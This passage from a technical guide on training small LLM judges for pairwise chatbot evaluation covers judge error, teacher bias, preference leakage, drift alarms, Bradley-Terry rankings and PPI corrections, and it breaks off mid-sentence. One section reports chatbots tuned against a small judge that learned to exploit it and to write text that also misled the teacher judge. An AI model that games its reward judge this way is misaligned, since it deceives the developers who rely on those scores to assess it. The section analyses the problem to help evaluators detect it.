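A ranking depends on totals, so errors that favour each chatbot equally often largely cancel out. Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer on a share *w* of pairs and chatbot B on the rest. If the judge errs on a share *e*ᴬ of the pairs that A should win and *e*ᴮ of those that B should win, then

A's measured win rate = *w*(1 − *e*ᴬ) + (1 − *w*)*e*ᴮ

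Take two chatbots that are close, with *w* = 52%, and two very different judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on single pairs | A's measured win rate | Chatbot ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 30% of pairs, whichever chatbot should win | 70% | 50.8% | A (correct) |
| Errs on 5% of all pairs, always in favour of B | 95% | 47.0% | B (wrong) |

The poor judge's ranking is correct, although it takes about 15,000 pairs to distinguish its small lead for A from chance. Adding more pairs doesn't correct the good judge's ranking, which is wrong.

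In Zheng and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 and Claude matched only 53% to 54% of single Arena votes when ties were included, but the win rates they produced for nine chatbots were close to people's. Several of those chatbots were far apart in quality, which makes them easier to rank correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used pairwise verdicts to predict how capable 16 newer models were, and the prediction errors were similar with each of three judges. All three judges were among the strongest models of their time, so the finding may not extend to small judges.

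The opposite failure tends to appear when one chatbot has a feature that the judge overrates. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a chatbot with only 8 billion parameters that had learned to win a pairwise judge's verdicts scored 90.8% in one part of Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.5%. Measuring a judge's agreement with people on ordinary pairs would not have revealed the problem, because those pairs contain no answers like this chatbot's.

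An evaluator who wants rankings should calculate each chatbot's win rate twice on the same pairs, once from people's labels and once from the small judge's, and compare the two. If the judge favours one chatbot by 5 percentage points and the others by none, its verdicts cannot show that this chatbot is better when it leads by only 3. The check should include some chatbots that were absent from the judge's training data.

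A single correlation between the two rankings is weaker evidence. With six chatbots, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.99, and one weak chatbot at the bottom can produce most of the correlation. Judging more pairs reduces the error in each win rate, but only adding chatbots narrows this interval.

When a judge picks which of two answers a user will see, or which examples go into a training set, its errors don't cancel out, because each verdict has its own effect. For these uses, the evaluator should rely on accuracy on individual pairs, especially close ones.

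## Failures on new material and preferences inherited from the teacher

A small judge's test scores apply only to pairs like those in the test. In use, it will compare answers to new questions, answers from newer chatbots and perhaps answers from chatbots that learned from its own teacher. Its accuracy can then fall even though the judge has not changed.

### Outside the training format

Huang, Qu and colleagues ran four trained judges on one another's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus-13B to score single answers, and Auto-J-13B to do both. The first three columns show the share of labels each judge matched, and the last shows the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's.

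| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Changes of format hurt performance most. Prometheus was almost useless when it had to pick a winner, but reached 45% to 54% when it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores. New pairs in a familiar format were less of a problem. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM and Auto-J beat PandaLM, although PandaLM was 16 points behind JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test. On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the four judges, all trained on single turns, scored 49% to 55%, while GPT-4 scored 67%.

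The most worrying result is on LLMBar, which has four sets of pairs where the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The trained judges scored 17% to 47% on these sets, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

The trained judges also responded poorly to new instructions. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the format they had learned. Prompts about one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to Auto-J and Prometheus. The one large exception was a safety prompt that raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety comparisons from 72% to 87%.

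### Task-specific classifiers

To find out what such judges learn, Huang and colleagues trained three models on JudgeLM's data: Vicuna-7B writing its verdict as text, Vicuna-7B with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of the size. Their accuracies were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Measured by F1 score, where 100 means identical verdicts, the small judges scored 83 to 85 against one another but only 64 to 65 against GPT-4. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned all three into task-specific classifiers, fitted to one set of labels and without a general ability to evaluate answers.

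The resemblance alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because three models that learn from the same labels will give similar verdicts even if what they learn is sound. The comparison also used a later version of GPT-4 than the one that labelled the data, and the later version's F1 score against those labels was only 73. The failures on LLMBar are better evidence, because they suggest that the judges had learned to reward polish.

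Much of this does not matter if the task is fixed. An evaluator who always uses one prompt and one output format does not need a judge that can follow others, and can benefit from a classifier that performs almost as well at a twentieth of the size. But the chatbots' answers can still change. A judge that relies on polish will fail once a chatbot starts to write fluent mistakes, as in the bread example, so the evaluator should include pairs of this kind in the test.

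### Referring doubtful pairs to the teacher

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues let the small judge decide the pairs it is confident about and send the rest to GPT-4. They measured confidence by averaging the entropy of the judge's token probabilities over its output, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. They also tried subtracting the entropy of the same model before training, which made little difference on average.

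For a judge with a classification layer, the entropy of its three probabilities is enough. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.39 for an output of 90%, 5% and 5%, and 0.90 for one of 60%, 30% and 10%.

When JudgeLM-7B sent the less confident half of its pairs to GPT-4, its average accuracy over four collections rose from 69.7% to 77.5%. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9%, with twice as many calls. On PandaLM's pairs, GPT-4 helped mainly on the less confident half. JudgeLM was right on 80% of the half it was confident about, so it must have been right on only about 57% of the other half, where GPT-4 reached about 70%. GPT-4 would have scored about 81% on the confident half, so using it there would have improved accuracy very little.

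*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found that sending uncertain pairs to a strong judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

Referring low-confidence pairs to the teacher cannot correct confident errors, and it keeps the evaluator dependent on the teacher. The evaluator should refer pairs that fall below a fixed confidence threshold instead of referring a fixed share of pairs. The share referred will rise when the material becomes unfamiliar, which is a useful warning. The evaluator can retrain on the teacher's labels for these pairs, along with labels for a random sample, since the referred pairs are mostly hard ones.

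### Answers from newer chatbots

Singh and colleagues measured how trained judges perform on newer chatbots. They split open models into two groups by their success on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, while the newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%.

The researchers trained one set of judges on the older models' answers and another on the newer models' answers, with 70,000 examples each. GPT-4o wrote the judgments. A third set trained on the older answers, then for one more pass on the newer ones. The table shows results for judges trained with DPO, on questions not in the training data. A judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, so guessing at random on each call would score 25%.

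| Judge | Answers used in training | Score on older answers | Score on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Older | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| | Older, then newer | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| | Newer | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Older | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| | Newer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
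| | Older | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| | Newer | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points across three training methods. But the untrained models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so much of the drop may be because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot.

Comparing two judges on the same newer answers avoids this problem. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO, and by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised training alone. Judges trained on older answers were still much better than untrained ones. On the newer answers, Ministral and Mistral got about 86% of the improvement that training on newer answers would have given them, though Llama got less than half.

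Judges retrained on newer answers judged older answers about as well as judges trained on the older ones. With DPO, their scores ranged from 2.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. An evaluator can therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one and still evaluate older chatbots.

Continuing to train the old judge was less effective than retraining from scratch. On newer answers it recovered 3.3 of the 7.0 points for Llama, 0.7 of the 4.4 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral. The retrained judges remained 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead, although Singh and colleagues write that the benefit of retraining from scratch "largely disappears" after continued training. The comparison is not quite even, because the continued judges had about 1,000 updates on newer answers and the retrained ones had 2,800. Lowering DPO's β from 1.0 to 0.1, which lets the judge move further from its earlier version, helped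 Llama but left Mistral at 62.4%, below its score before the extra training.

### Questions the judge has not seen

New questions lowered scores at least as much as new chatbots did. Judges trained with DPO scored 2.8 to 9.4 points lower on new questions than on new answers to their training questions. The largest judge, Mistral 24B, lost the most. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by less than 2 points, so the new questions were not much harder.

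The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Training on newer answers improved performance there by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and new questions reduced it by 1.2 to 4.5. An evaluator who replaces the question set should still retest the judge, even if the chatbots stay the same.

### How the teacher's taste reaches the small judge

A teacher with a self-preference bias picks its own answers too often. The input does not identify who wrote each answer, so the small judge learns the features that predict the teacher's verdicts, such as a confident tone or many details. It can then favour those features in any chatbot's answers.

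Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the result. They trained Mistral-7B on about 3,400 pairs with GPT-4's judgments, and a second copy on the same pairs with GPT-3.5's judgments. Both then judged MT-Bench pairs in which GPT-4 faced another chatbot:

| Judge | Share of pairs won by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| People | 62.8% |
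| Mistral-7B taught by GPT-3.5 | 66.5% |
| Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4 | 75.3% |

The small judges could not declare ties, which may account for part of the gap between them and people. Ties cannot explain the 8.8-point gap between the two small judges, which started from the same model and trained on the same pairs.

In a harder test, GPT-4 wrote deliberately flawed answers and another model wrote the better ones. The judge taught by GPT-4 chose the better answer on 18.2% of pairs, the one taught by GPT-3.5 on 26.9%, and Mistral-7B without this training on 32.2%. All three are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so a general preference for fluent text explains much of the failure, and training made the failure worse.

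The bias came from the explanations as well as the labels. When Liu and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two teachers gave the same label, the judge taught by GPT-4 still did worse on the flawed answers, though the gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. GPT-4's explanations often praised depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers. A classifier that learns only from labels would avoid the bias that comes from explanations.

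Their remedy uses a cheaper model, called the assistant, which does not share the teacher's preference:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher. A separate model trains with DPO on the pairs where the two agree.
2. That model's change in log-probability serves as a score for each answer. The researchers keep only pairs in which the labelled winner leads by more than a set margin.
3. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take them into account.
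4. The small judge trains on the remaining labels and the new explanations.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on the flawed answers rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and GPT-4's share of wins fell from 75.3% to 68.7%. Agreement with people on MT-Bench changed little, from 70.0% to 71.5%. Accuracy on the flawed answers depends heavily on the margin, however. It was 39.1% at a margin of 5, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10.

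Changing the teacher reduced this bias almost as much as the full method did. A judge taught only by Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.0% on the flawed answers, compared with 37.3% for the full method with Qwen as the assistant. But that judge was 4 to 5 points less accurate on two of the ordinary preference tests, so GPT-4's labels were still useful.

A small judge may be more biased than its teacher, so measuring the teacher's bias does not put an upper limit on the small judge's. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), a study of distillation in general, the smaller models often relied on misleading cues more than their teachers did.

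### Preference leakage

Many developers train chatbots on answers written by a stronger model. If that model is related to the judge, the judge may overrate the chatbot because the two have similar styles. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another. For each copy, the researchers calculated

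relative gain = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers the two teachers in the comparison. The leakage score is the mean gain of the two copies. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, the gain is 20% for each student, and the leakage score is 20%.

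The score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5-14B as the student. Two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, so the near-zero result does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

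| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method, and was only 5.2% when the student learned from the judge's preferences between answers instead of copying its answers. Mixing in other data reduced the leakage, but no share of judge-generated data was small enough to eliminate it.

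The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, yet a small trained classifier picked the correct author from the three students 82.4% of the time. Style and formatting were an important part of the signal. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

These experiments used large judges, while Liu and colleagues tested small judges on the teacher's own answers. Neither study tested a small judge on chatbots that had copied its teacher, but together the results give good reason to expect the same bias. An evaluator should record which models supplied each chatbot's training data, where developers disclose this.

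Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on human-labelled pairs that included a chatbot trained on the outputs of GPT-4 or related models. GPT-4 wrongly favoured that chatbot more often than its rival, by 17.8 points. The gap was 18.3 points when the prompt warned GPT-4 to be fair and 15.6 when it used reasoning. Adjusting its outputs with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3.

### Tuning a chatbot against the small judge

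Developers may also use the small judge to choose between versions of a chatbot, or as the reward in training. Both uses push the chatbot towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a trick, and the judge always prefers those answers to ones without it. If the judge picks the best of 64 answers, its pick will contain the trick 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* followed this process through full training runs, using small judges trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. When the judges did not reason, the chatbots eventually received nearly the maximum reward from the small judge, while the teacher's scores for them rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor detailed criteria written by the teacher prevented it.

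With reasoning judges, the teacher's scores kept rising only because the chatbots had learned to write text that misled the teacher as well. The researchers discovered this by reading the answers. The trick still worked after they rewrote the teacher's prompt to target it.

The pairwise judges in the study matched the teacher's labels on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it, but both still led to chatbots that exploited them.

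A developer who tunes against a small judge needs a different judge for the final evaluation, preferably from another model family. People should also read a sample of the winning answers throughout training, because answers that exploit the small judge's errors may also win under a second LLM judge.

### Monitoring and retraining

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the material changes. An evaluator can check for it by regularly sending a random sample of new pairs to the teacher and a smaller sample to people.

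| Warning sign | Check | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency falls | Measure the teacher's consistency on the same new pairs | If it has fallen too, the answers are probably closer in quality. If not, the small judge is struggling with the new material. |
| Disagreement with fresh teacher labels grows | Have the teacher relabel some of the original test pairs | If many of its labels have changed, the teacher is different. If not, the new material is the likely cause. |
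| Chatbots trained on the teacher's outputs gain | Compare their win rates with people's, or with those from an unrelated judge | A gap that other chatbots do not show suggests an inherited preference. |

The second check is necessary because a newer version of the teacher may apply a different standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which successive releases of a hosted judge did not reliably improve accuracy and were not interchangeable.

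DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe a useful design for the third check in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, then compared judges' scores with those of a control judge. If a judge favours Claude's style, its scores should rise relative to the control's as the models train on more of Claude's text. They flag a bias only if the effect appears in both models with a confidence interval that excludes zero. No judge met this criterion, but the test used single-answer scores and only 200 scenarios.

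Repeated checks create false alarms. When Li applied a standard 5% significance test after every new item, it raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own alarm works like a series of bets, and an evaluator can adapt it to teacher labels. Suppose the small judge normally agrees with the teacher on 85% of pairs. Start with a value of 1, then multiply it by 0.85 after each agreement and by 1.85 after each disagreement. At 85% agreement, the average multiplier is

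0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 1.85 = 1

so the value has no tendency to grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks. If agreement drops to 70%, the value will usually reach 20 after 40 to 50 pairs. The evaluator should set the normal rate slightly low, to allow for error in measuring it.

Each important subject or language needs its own alarm. In Li's tests, separate alarms for each topic detected a mild drop in quality that affected only one topic, but an overall alarm never did, even when the strong judge checked 30% of the items. The threshold has to rise in proportion to the number of alarms, for example from 20 to 200 for ten subjects.

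If the material has changed, the evaluator should label new pairs from the current questions and chatbots and retrain from the original model. Including some older pairs is a sensible precaution, although Singh and colleagues did not test a mixture. If the teacher has changed, mixing its new labels with the old ones would train the small judge on two standards, so the evaluator should relabel the older pairs too. If the fault is an inherited preference, more labels from the same teacher will reinforce it, so the new labels should come from people or an unrelated model.

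The retrained judge then has to pass the original tests and a test on the new material. Its win rates are not directly comparable with its predecessor's, so an evaluator who is charting a chatbot's progress has to run the new judge on the stored answers from the chatbot's earlier versions.

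## Turning verdicts into rankings, and when the small judge pays for itself

To compare two chatbots, an evaluator needs only a win rate, with each tie counting as half a win. With more chatbots, each pair has its own win rate, and the evaluator has to combine these rates into one score per chatbot.

### From win rates to strengths

The usual way to turn verdicts into rankings is the Bradley–Terry model from the section on training data. It gives each chatbot a strength θ, and chatbot *i* beats chatbot *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

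A win rate of 70% corresponds to a gap in strength of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a win rate of 60% to a gap of 0.41. These gaps can be added, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.25, and the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time.

Real win rates rarely fit this exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the results most likely. It maximises

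Σ *W*ᵢⱼ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), summed over every *i* and *j*

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*. Suppose each pairing has 100 pairs, and A beats C on only 70 of them:

| Pairing | Observed wins | Wins according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 67 |
| B against C | 60 | 57 |
| A against C | 70 | 73 |

The strengths are 0.57 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.42 for C. Only the differences matter, so the program can set the average to zero. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points, so A leads B by 123 points.

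The model keeps each chatbot's total number of wins, which is 140 for A in both columns. If every pairing has the same number of pairs, ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by total wins. The model is most useful when some pairings have few pairs or none.

### Preferences that form a circle

Bradley–Terry assumes that a judge that prefers chatbot A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions whose leaderboard compares every chatbot with one fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated it on 4.0% of questions when the three chatbots were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts violated it on 21% to 23% of questions, regardless of the gap in quality.

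Position bias causes some of these violations. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. But some remained even on questions where the order made no difference. A judge may change its criteria from pair to pair, for example by preferring an accurate answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a brief one, and the brief one to the accurate one because it is easier to read.

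Across all the questions, the violations mostly cancelled out, and the overall win rates of the 20 chatbots contained no circles. The win rates were still not fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also reports no full circles among school texts. Nearly all the violations there involved ties, as when a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C.

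Small mismatches matter when a leaderboard uses a single baseline. GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus, but below it when the baseline is Llama 3 70B. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Some of these rank changes are probably due to chance. With the Llama baseline, GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by one percentage point, which is too small a lead to be reliable with 805 questions.

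The choice of baseline also determines how informative each comparison is. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on the 750 questions of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with a ranking based on all pairings. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model. It beat every other model on about 500 questions, so those questions were almost no help in comparing the others. Very weak baselines had the opposite problem of losing too often, and models from the middle of the ranking worked best.

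Even with a good baseline, many questions don't separate two chatbots. To detect that one chatbot does better than another on 55% of the questions that do separate them, an evaluator needs 617 such questions. This takes about 1,010 questions in total with the most informative baseline and about 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

Comparing every chatbot with every other avoids having to choose a baseline. For 22 chatbots and 750 questions, this means judging 173,250 pairs of answers, compared with 15,750 for a single baseline, so a cheap judge helps. To add a chatbot to an existing ranking, Xu and colleagues use a tournament that matches it against opponents of similar strength. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of chatbots, so a chatbot joining 50 others needs to face about six of them instead of all 50. The resulting rankings were nearly as good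 as those from all pairings.

Comparing all pairings raised the rank correlation with Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%. Correcting AlpacaEval's results for answer length raised it much more, to 95.0%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. But the Arena ranking in this test had also been adjusted for style, which favours any method that makes a similar adjustment. Length can also be a sign of quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length made rankings worse on two collections where the better answers tended to be longer. An evaluator should therefore correct for length only after checking, with human labels, that the judge favours longer answers more than people do.

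### What judge errors do to a win rate

Using all pairings does not remove the judge's own errors. If *w* is A's true win rate and the judge recognises a share *q*ᴬ of A's wins and *q*ᴮ of B's, the earlier formula for the measured win rate, which leaves out ties, becomes

measured win rate = *w* *q*ᴬ + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*ᴮ)

If the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, regardless of which chatbot should win, a true win rate of 70% appears as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. When the error rate is the same in both directions, as it is here, errors pull every win rate towards 50% without changing which chatbot is ahead.

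Solving the equation for *w* recovers the true figure:

*w* = (measured win rate + *q*ᴮ − 1) / (*q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42/0.6, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result.

Unequal error rates are more dangerous. If the judge correctly labels 90% of A's wins but only 70% of B's, two equally good chatbots appear to split their wins 60 to 40 in A's favour, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula again recovers the true win rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. This judge overstates A's win rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%.

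Such distortions can occur even when a judge agrees closely with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that matches people on 90% of pairs can overstate one chatbot's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without human labels or further assumptions, two chatbots can be safely ranked only if their scores differ by more than 20 points.

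### Correcting the win rate with human labels

The correction needs *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ, which the evaluator has to estimate from pairs that people have labelled. The uncertainty in these estimates belongs in the final result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, base their confidence interval on this variance:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *w*² *q*ᴬ(1 − *q*ᴬ)/*m*ᴬ + (1 − *w*)² *q*ᴮ(1 − *q*ᴮ)/*m*ᴮ] / (*q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ − 1)²

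where *p* is the measured win rate on *n* pairs, and *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ are the numbers of labelled pairs that A and B won. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. The denominator makes the result very uncertain when the judge is weak.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes for six chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide.

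Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labelled sample differently. It measures how far the judge's win rate is from people's on the labelled pairs and applies the same adjustment to the rest:

estimate = judge's win rate on the other pairs + (people's win rate − judge's win rate) on the labelled pairs

A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

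Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and people's labels, divided by the product of (1 + *m*/*n*) and the variance of the verdicts, where *m* is the number of labelled pairs and *n* the number of others.

For the judge that recognises 90% of A's wins and 70% of B's, the best λ with 200 labelled pairs and 10,000 unlabelled ones is 0.61. Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of the unlabelled pairs and 63% of the labelled ones, while people prefer A in 52% of the labelled ones. The judge's higher figure on the labelled pairs suggests that this sample happened to favour A, so the estimate falls from 52% to 52 + 0.61 × (60 − 63) = 50.2%.

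This is what each method would give on average for two equally good chatbots:

| Method | A's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction from error rates | 50% | ±9.1 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest margin and the only wrong answer. The error-rate correction does worse than using human labels alone. With equal error rates and unlimited verdicts, it beats them only if the judge is right on more than about 85% of pairs. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

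*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the error-rate correction for an imperfect judge, and that no method beats PPI++ when there are only two outcomes. It also compares the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

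But each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled pairs, and the standard formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from these labels alone. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing. They were weak on this material, with *q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 means guessing and 2 means perfect.

PPI also requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs under study. Suppose the labels come from an older comparison in which A won 70% of the pairs. The judge would have given A 72% in that comparison, so PPI would subtract only 2 points from the new one and report 58% instead of 50%. The error-rate correction would still give 50%, as long as the judge's error rates had not changed.

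A judge's error rates often change from one chatbot to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked single answers to biology questions as right or wrong. For one judge, the equivalent of *q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ − 1 was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The correction also magnifies mistakes. A 5-point shift in the judge's verdicts towards one chatbot moves the corrected win rate by 8 points when *q*ᴬ + *q*ᴮ − 1 is 0.6, and by 25 points when it is 0.2.

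The safest approach is to label a random sample from each pairing and use PPI++. The evaluator can then estimate the ranking's uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling the labelled and unlabelled questions separately, correcting all the win rates and refitting the Bradley–Terry model each time. If A ranks above B in only 80% of the repetitions, the evaluator should report that their order is uncertain.

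### Sharing human labels across chatbots

Ten chatbots make 45 pairings, so collecting 200 human labels for each pairing would take 9,000 labels. DIAL (September 2026), the method by Cai and colleagues that relates human preferences to patterns in the judges' scores, needs far fewer because it uses the same human votes to estimate the whole ranking. It first scores the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts, with an extra term for position bias. The main pattern in these scores is roughly the judges' consensus on how the chatbots compare, and DIAL uses human votes to estimate how closely people's preferences follow it. It then decides how much weight to give the judges' verdicts by testing how well different weights predict human votes left out of the calculation.

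Estimating the position term does not require judging every pair in both orders. For example, it is enough for A to come first against B, B against C, and C against A. Judging each pair only once can halve the number of calls needed for a ranking, although the individual labels remain less reliable.

The saving in human votes comes from estimating fewer numbers. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone means estimating 19 differences in strength, while placing people on the judges' consensus takes one number. With *n* votes, the average excess loss from estimation error is about 19/(2*n*) using human votes alone and 1/(2*n*) using the consensus. The consensus adds a fixed error if people's preferences differ from it. If that error is 0.01, relying on the consensus is better up to about 900 votes, after which human votes alone are better. DIAL's adjustable weight lets it move from the consensus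 to human votes alone.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and 20 chatbots from Arena, and it ranked the chatbots well even with few human votes. With fewer than 800 human votes, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes alone sometimes had no finite solution, which can happen when a chatbot wins or loses all its pairs. With 800 or more, a simpler method that also combines judges' verdicts with human votes came within 0.013 of DIAL's rank correlation, so DIAL's main advantage is when there are very few human votes. DIAL has no separate outcome for ties, and a single human ranking can hide disagreement between groups of users.

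### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what correction can achieve. A judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the PPI++ example, ρ² is 0.375, so each label is worth up to 1.6 and the 200 labels are worth at most 320. Unlimited verdicts from the judge cannot raise this further.

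They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. A judge that is no better than the model it evaluates can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes two possible outcomes, randomly chosen labels, and a method that is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. DIAL assumes that human preferences resemble the judges', so it can save more labels, but its ranking may be biased if they don't.

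In a pairwise test, the evaluated model's score is its win rate. If a new chatbot wins 85% of its pairs and the judge agrees with people on 80%, the limit applies. Between two closely matched chatbots, the win rate is near 50% and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the theorem says nothing. The formula with ρ still does. For a judge with equal error rates and two equally good chatbots, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus 1:

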